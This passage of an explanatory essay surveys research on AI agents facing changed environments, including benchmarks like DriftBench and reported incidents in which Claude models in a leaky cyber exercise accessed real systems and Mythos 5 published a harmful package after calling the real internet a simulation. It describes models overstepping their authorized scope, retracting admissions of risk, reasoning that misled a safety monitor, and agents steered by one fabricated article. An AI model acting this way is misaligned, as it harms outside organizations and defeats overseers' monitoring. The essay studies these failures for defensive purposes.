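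*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces DriftBench, a benchmark that measures both missed changes and false alarms. It has 880 pairs of a skill and a possible change. Of these, 174 contain harmful changes that a language model proposed, and 107 contain real harmful changes from software registries and change logs. The other 599 contain harmless changes. Some alter only the formatting, and 250 alter an actual value that the skill doesn't depend on.

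The monitor SkillGuard uses a language model to decide which values a skill depends on, then checks only those. It raised no false alarms on the 599 harmless pairs and caught between 24% and 76% of the harmful changes, depending on the language model. A simpler monitor that checked every value it could find gave false alarms in 40% of harmless cases and caught only 30% of harmful changes. At those rates, an alarm from the simpler monitor would slightly lower the probability that a skill was broken, since it went off more often in harmless cases than in harmful ones.

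Fan and colleagues also used SkillGuard to scan 49 real skills against live services. It found 12 of the 22 skills they already knew were out of date. It also flagged two others, and closer inspection showed that both were out of date. Running each skill in a realistic environment would be the most reliable way to find the rest, but it takes far more work.

A language model repairs outdated skills much more often when it knows which assumption has failed. In one attempt, a model repaired 10% of outdated skills when told only that the skill was stale. It repaired 60% when given a plain description of the change, and 78% when given a record of the failed assumption and its place in the document. The sample was too small to establish a difference between the last two results. Success mostly meant that the new value had replaced the old one, so these results don't prove that the repaired skills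 worked. Changes in how a user logs in were harder to repair because they may require a new procedure, and the model repaired none of the three cases.

### What synthetic tasks show about deployed agents

Agents also score low on other synthetic tests. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 227 tasks in which a change partway through spoils the obvious plan, for example by raising the price of a flight the agent was about to buy. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35% of the tasks. Common errors were acting on outdated information, misjudging what had changed, and not checking that the new plan had worked. Opus 4.6 is older than the models in the October experiments, so its score is a poor guide to current agents. The errors may persist even if scores improve, since GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5 made similar ones.

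A low score can also have little to do with the change. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested five models in a grid game with hidden rules, unreliable readings and conditions that shifted every 25 steps. The best success rate was 50%, on the smallest grid. The models gathered information mainly in their first steps and then almost stopped, which is a poor strategy when conditions keep shifting. The agent's own movements became less reliable at step 100, but the four stronger models' successful games on the smallest grid lasted only 23 to 43 steps on average. Most of those games therefore ended before that change and provide no evidence of how well the models adapted to it.

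Changes are also more common in the main test of *AdaExploreBench*, where every episode contains one, than in ordinary work. In the clinic task, an agent that reread every page before confirming would avoid every error of this kind. If one real booking in 1,000 changed midway, the same habit would take about 1,000 extra checks to prevent each error. That may be worthwhile for an insurance payment, where rereading one page takes seconds, but not for a job with hundreds of such values. Of the experiments described here, only DriftBench measures false alarms on a large scale.

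Most of the changes also break something the agent was already relying on. None of the main tests measures whether an agent would discover that a blocked option had become available. DreamerV2 missed this kind of change when the lava became harmless. A language-model agent with a note that a booking site rejects large trucks might never try to book one again, even if the site began accepting them.

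Fan and colleagues' scan of real skills is the evidence closest to deployment. Nearly half of the skills were out of date, although the scan covered 49 skills from one collection, which may not be typical. The clinic experiment used an artificial setting, but designers can still apply its lesson by displaying the current value where the agent makes its decision, instead of relying on the agent to go back and look. A simulated workplace may still be a poor guide if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Some models have also mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

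## Frontier models that explained away evidence about their surroundings

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release in November 2025. When he told the model that the year was 2025, it insisted that it was still 2024. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that the model rejected his proof and suggested that he was deliberately misleading it. The model changed its answer only after a web search. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes the model's reply, which included the phrase "a massive case of temporal shock".

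Other users had similar experiences. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post from April 2025, describes an earlier model that attributed dates in 2025 to an error in the user's computer clock. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a writer asking Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent AI news. The model's standing instructions gave the date as November 18, 2025, but its written reasoning placed that date in the future and doubted that GPT-5 existed. The model then edited the newsletter as fiction.

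### How a training cutoff makes the present look like the future

Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* attributes Karpathy's exchange to training data that ended in 2024 and an initial lack of internet access. People go on writing about a year long after it ends, so a model's training data contain relatively little about the last months before its cutoff, the date the data end. A model may therefore place its own cutoff too early. In a comparison in *LLMLagBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024, while its developer gave January 2025. Claude 3 Opus answered 2021, about two years too early.

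Developers release models months after the training data end, and people then use them for a year or more. Even before seeing any evidence, a model should therefore expect the current date to be later than its training cutoff. Gemini 3 instead reasoned as if the hazard rate were zero and nothing could have changed since its training. This ruled out the true explanation, that time had passed, and the most likely explanations left were a trick, a faulty clock or a work of fiction.

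van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's sense of the present in two ways. They asked it for the current year, and they also gave it phrases such as "In 1960 there" to see whether it continued in the past tense. The first year for which the model preferred the present or future tense counted as its implied current year. In models trained to follow instructions, both methods gave a year within one year of the cutoff for that later training.

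The two measures diverged when the researchers changed the year in the prompt. They tried 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250, on a small model trained with the year in its prompt. It stated the target year correctly 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Most of the targets were very distant, so the second figure looks worse than it would in ordinary use. With a target of 2029, both measures matched exactly. The largest Qwen3.5 model they tested always stated the right year, and its tenses matched for 53% of the targets. The study doesn't show that verb tense affects reasoning, but a similar mismatch could explain how Gemini 3 could repeat the date in its instructions and still treat it as fictional.

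Models also often mistake genuine news from after their training cutoff for fabrication. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) gave four models passages of recent news one at a time, along with the date, and asked whether each was fabricated. The models answered yes for 98% of the invented passages, but also for 46% of the genuine ones. The rate for genuine passages ranged from 20% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68% for Claude Sonnet 5. If one passage in a hundred is invented, a yes raises the probability that a given passage is invented from 1% to only about 2%.

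### Tests that were not sealed off

A mistake about the date usually does little harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed three much more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident.

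The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. According to the prompts, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. The prompts also didn't specify which systems belonged to the exercise.

The models were in an exercise, but not everything they could reach was part of it. In terms of Duhem's problem, signs of the real internet counted against the auxiliary assumption that the test was sealed, and much less against the hypothesis that there was a test. A simple mistake by the people running the exercise would have explained how the models could be in a test and still see signs of the real internet.

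### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Claude Mythos 5 saw many signs that it was online, including a large number of real web domains and a registration page protected against automated sign-ups. In its reasoning, it described these as "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". It had decided to publish a harmful software package on a public registry. Early on, it noted that the registration page seemed to be on the real internet and that publishing the package there would be wrong. At its next action, it concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

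According to Anthropic's July account, the model gave two reasons. It didn't recognize the organizations that had certified the sites' identities, although they were genuine, and the systems showed a date in 2026. Gemini 3 made the same mistake about the date. Mythos 5 later published the package, and fifteen outside systems ran it. Some of these were automated scanners, which the model took for scripted actors in the exercise.

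Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize such evidence by showing separate instances of the model each output from the original run without the preceding context. These instances classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated only three outputs, about 1%, as real. It described 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address whether the other 27% were real.

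Part of this gap is reasonable. The separate instances had to answer a direct question, while the original model was working on a task. Only the original model had read a prompt describing the environment as a simulation, which gave it good reason to doubt at first that a website was real. But that doubt should weaken as evidence accumulates. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each independent sign was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten signs would bring the odds to about even, and twenty would bring them to about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the real internet.

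Mythos 5 avoided this conclusion by assuming a more elaborate simulation each time. A perfect replica of the internet would produce the same outputs as the real one, so no output could be evidence against the replica hypothesis. But Mythos 5 should have given that hypothesis a very low probability at the start, because somebody would have had to build the replica for one exercise.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of answers. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, the figure had fallen to about 15%, and it later came close to zero. It rose to about 40% after a summary replaced the model's earlier context for the second and last time. This suggests that the accumulated record of the model's own reasoning had helped keep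 the figure low.

The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time under ordinary questioning and 27% of the time when the question described the answer as a private note. When it admitted some risk, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of those cases, the model withdrew the admission and said it was certain the environment was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

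### Changing the evidence and running the model again

Asking a model about its actions shows only how it describes them, so Anthropic ran an experiment to see what influenced the actions themselves. It edited the transcript, reran Mythos 5 from that point, and recorded what the model did over the next few turns. One starting point was action 67, where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. Adding evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model stated that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without the added evidence, and in one replay it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless".

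Anthropic then inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. With this line added, the model never continued on its original course, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

In another experiment, Anthropic reminded the model that it could interact only with systems named in its task. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, in 55% when one turn of its own work followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this decline a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

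### Two other models with different assumptions

An internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 investigated its surroundings much more carefully. After its assigned target shut down, it spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it could reach was real. A security certificate exactly matched the genuine one, but a well-known public file store was missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was in a sealed replica with a false future date. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays of this period.

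Much later, the model recognized the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If every stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

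Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. Its target shared a name with a real company, and its reasoning correctly described the company's website as real. When asked directly, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real, but 75% of the time that it had authorization, usually on the assumption that the company had made an arrangement with the organizers. Adding a record of the company's long history made almost no difference, because Opus 4.7 already identified the company as real. A notice on the system prohibiting access reduced the share of replays in which it engaged the target from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

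| | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How its reasoning described the target | Simulated | Part of a sealed replica | Real, but included in the exercise |
| Evidence it read as real during the run | 1% | 31% | Not measured |
| Evidence separate instances read as real | 79% | 66% | Not measured |
| Effect of further signs that the target was real | Little | A few more runs stopped | Almost none |
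| Effect of an explicit statement | Original course ended | All runs stopped | All runs stopped |

The last row combines different experiments. For the internal model, Anthropic inserted a statement into the model's own reasoning that the target was real, and the model stopped in every run. The statement to Opus 4.7 was about permission. The 31% for the internal model covers only the period when it was debating the question, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1% for Mythos 5.

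### Outdated belief, bias or indifference

One explanation is that the models sincerely held a false belief. Their prompts gave them a reason for it, and training may have strengthened it. Many of Claude's training tasks take place in simulated environments, so a model that guesses "simulation" during training is usually right. Anthropic suggests that this may bias models towards the same guess whenever they are unsure. Mythos 5 justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour in about 0.025% of its training episodes by saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

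A sincere belief that its target was probably not real would not justify what Mythos 5 did. It once put the chance that the target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1% or 2% when Anthropic asked why it was continuing. If harming outsiders is more than about a hundred times as bad as abandoning an exercise, a 1% chance is reason enough to stop. The model also kept acting at about the same rate when its stated doubts rose sharply, so a false belief about the internet can't be the whole explanation.

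The experiments fit better with the idea that the model's reasoning was biased by a course it had already chosen. The reminder lost much of its effect after the model had worked for only a few turns, and the model acknowledged less risk as the run went on. But this explanation is also incomplete, because when Anthropic replayed Mythos 5 from action 58, before it had done anything harmful, adding evidence made no significant difference there either. The model may already have been committed to finishing the task, if not yet to a particular plan.

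Mythos 5 sometimes seemed indifferent to whether the internet was real. It noted five times that its next step would work either way, and it never systematically tested which was true. But none of those remarks concerned a harmful action, and a wholly indifferent model would have ignored the explicit statement. The simplest reading of the results is that the model avoided a target once the text left no doubt that it was real, but went ahead if any doubt remained. Given unambiguous evidence, the internal model similarly never attacked the real targets, but it always looked for simulated ones.

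Both models also had a strong incentive to find a way to continue. When Anthropic changed the internal model's instructions to let it end an impossible task without penalty, the model ended the task within four turns of losing its target in every replay. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up when it could no longer reach its target, but the command for giving up didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run. It treated the outside systems as part of the exercise and never called the environment simulated in its reasoning.

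Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a related pattern in Gemini. In three sets of artificial test scenarios, Gemini acted unethically more often when its reasoning described the situation as a puzzle or a simulation, and less often when it described a trap or a safety test. The team doubts that Gemini invented these descriptions to excuse itself, since the tests usually scored its actions and not its reasons. But the team's results don't establish that the descriptions caused the actions. Gemini was right that the scenarios were artificial, whereas the Claude models were wrong about the systems they reached.

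### Anthropic's revised account and the newer models

In its first account, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the training of models to act as their developers intend. It described the models' belief that they were in a simulation as arguably reasonable. It also took some comfort from the internal model's decision to stop, but the replays later showed how rare that outcome was. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

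Anthropic's methods have weaknesses. The models' answers changed with the wording of the questions. Edited transcripts can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, and a replay that starts midway already contains the earlier bad behaviour. Other language models graded most of the results, so Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated, one of these tools produced descriptions of a real environment. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce false descriptions.

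Anthropic was also assessing its own products. It has signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. In the system card for a later release, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty the incidents had created.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only when they had reasoned that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. The results show less bias in the newer models, but they don't show how those models would act in a real system they mistook for a simulation. An automated auditor was trying to provoke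 bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

Replays of the real incidents gave mixed results. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to proceed in every replay and Mythos 5.1 declined in about 85%. At the point where the internal model had begun to engage neighbouring systems, Mythos 5.1 declined in about three-quarters of replays, but Opus 5 almost never did.

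A follow-up experiment suggests that training can reduce the bias. Anthropic had removed some training tasks designed to teach Mythos 5 to respect boundaries, partly because it worried they made the model lazy. A version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers the removal a mistake.

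Biased reasoning can also mislead a system meant to catch it. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could. The reasoning repeatedly claimed that everything was simulated, which misled the monitor as well.

### When the anomaly is fabricated

If an agent gives up its assumptions as soon as something looks wrong, anybody who can put text in front of it could mislead it. Karpathy could have been playing a trick, so Gemini 3 had reason not to rely on his word alone. The web search results were better evidence because he didn't control them.

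Zhang and Stadie measured this danger in models that forecast events from the news. Adding a single invented article to a model's reading reversed 82% of the opposing forecasts on stock questions and 74% on questions from prediction markets. Rerunning the model without the article reversed 17% of the stock forecasts by chance. On the stock questions, a genuine article in the same position changed 22% of decisions, compared with 64% for an invented one, so the effect didn't come simply from adding something new to read.

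Several of these models had called nearly half the real news fabricated when asked about it directly, but when they were forecasting, they questioned the invented event in only about 6% of their written explanations. Their doubts depended more on the question than on the evidence. They also had some ability to compare sources. When told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, they identified it in 94% of cases.

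As with Mythos 5, the doubts recorded in Zhang and Stadie's reconstruction of one commercial forecasting system had little effect on what the system did. In 29% of the affected runs, a supervising model flagged that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor could replace the average forecast only when it was highly confident, and it did so in just 10 of 300 runs.

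Fabrications may also be getting harder to recognize. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), two older models separated genuine news from false claims much less clearly when another AI model had written the false claims than when they came from fact-checkers' archives. The two collections also differed in format and source, so the comparison doesn't show that AI authorship caused the difference.

An agent can be misled into treating a simulation as real or a real system as a simulation. Anthropic stopped Mythos 5's original plan by inserting a line of text that explicitly stated a host was real. Somebody could use a similar line to make an agent abandon legitimate work. A false sign of simulation is more dangerous because it could keep an agent going when it should stop. When Anthropic replaced the real company's name with a fictional one, the internal model never backed away.

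The agent can allow for this by requiring different amounts of evidence for different responses. Weak evidence that a target is real should be enough for it to pause and ask, since a false alarm does little harm. It should get confirmation from a source the target doesn't control before it treats the target as simulated and does something it can't undo. Similarly, if the agent that books delivery trucks received a message giving new bank details for its carrier, it could hold the payment at once, then call the carrier on the number it already had, not the one in the message.
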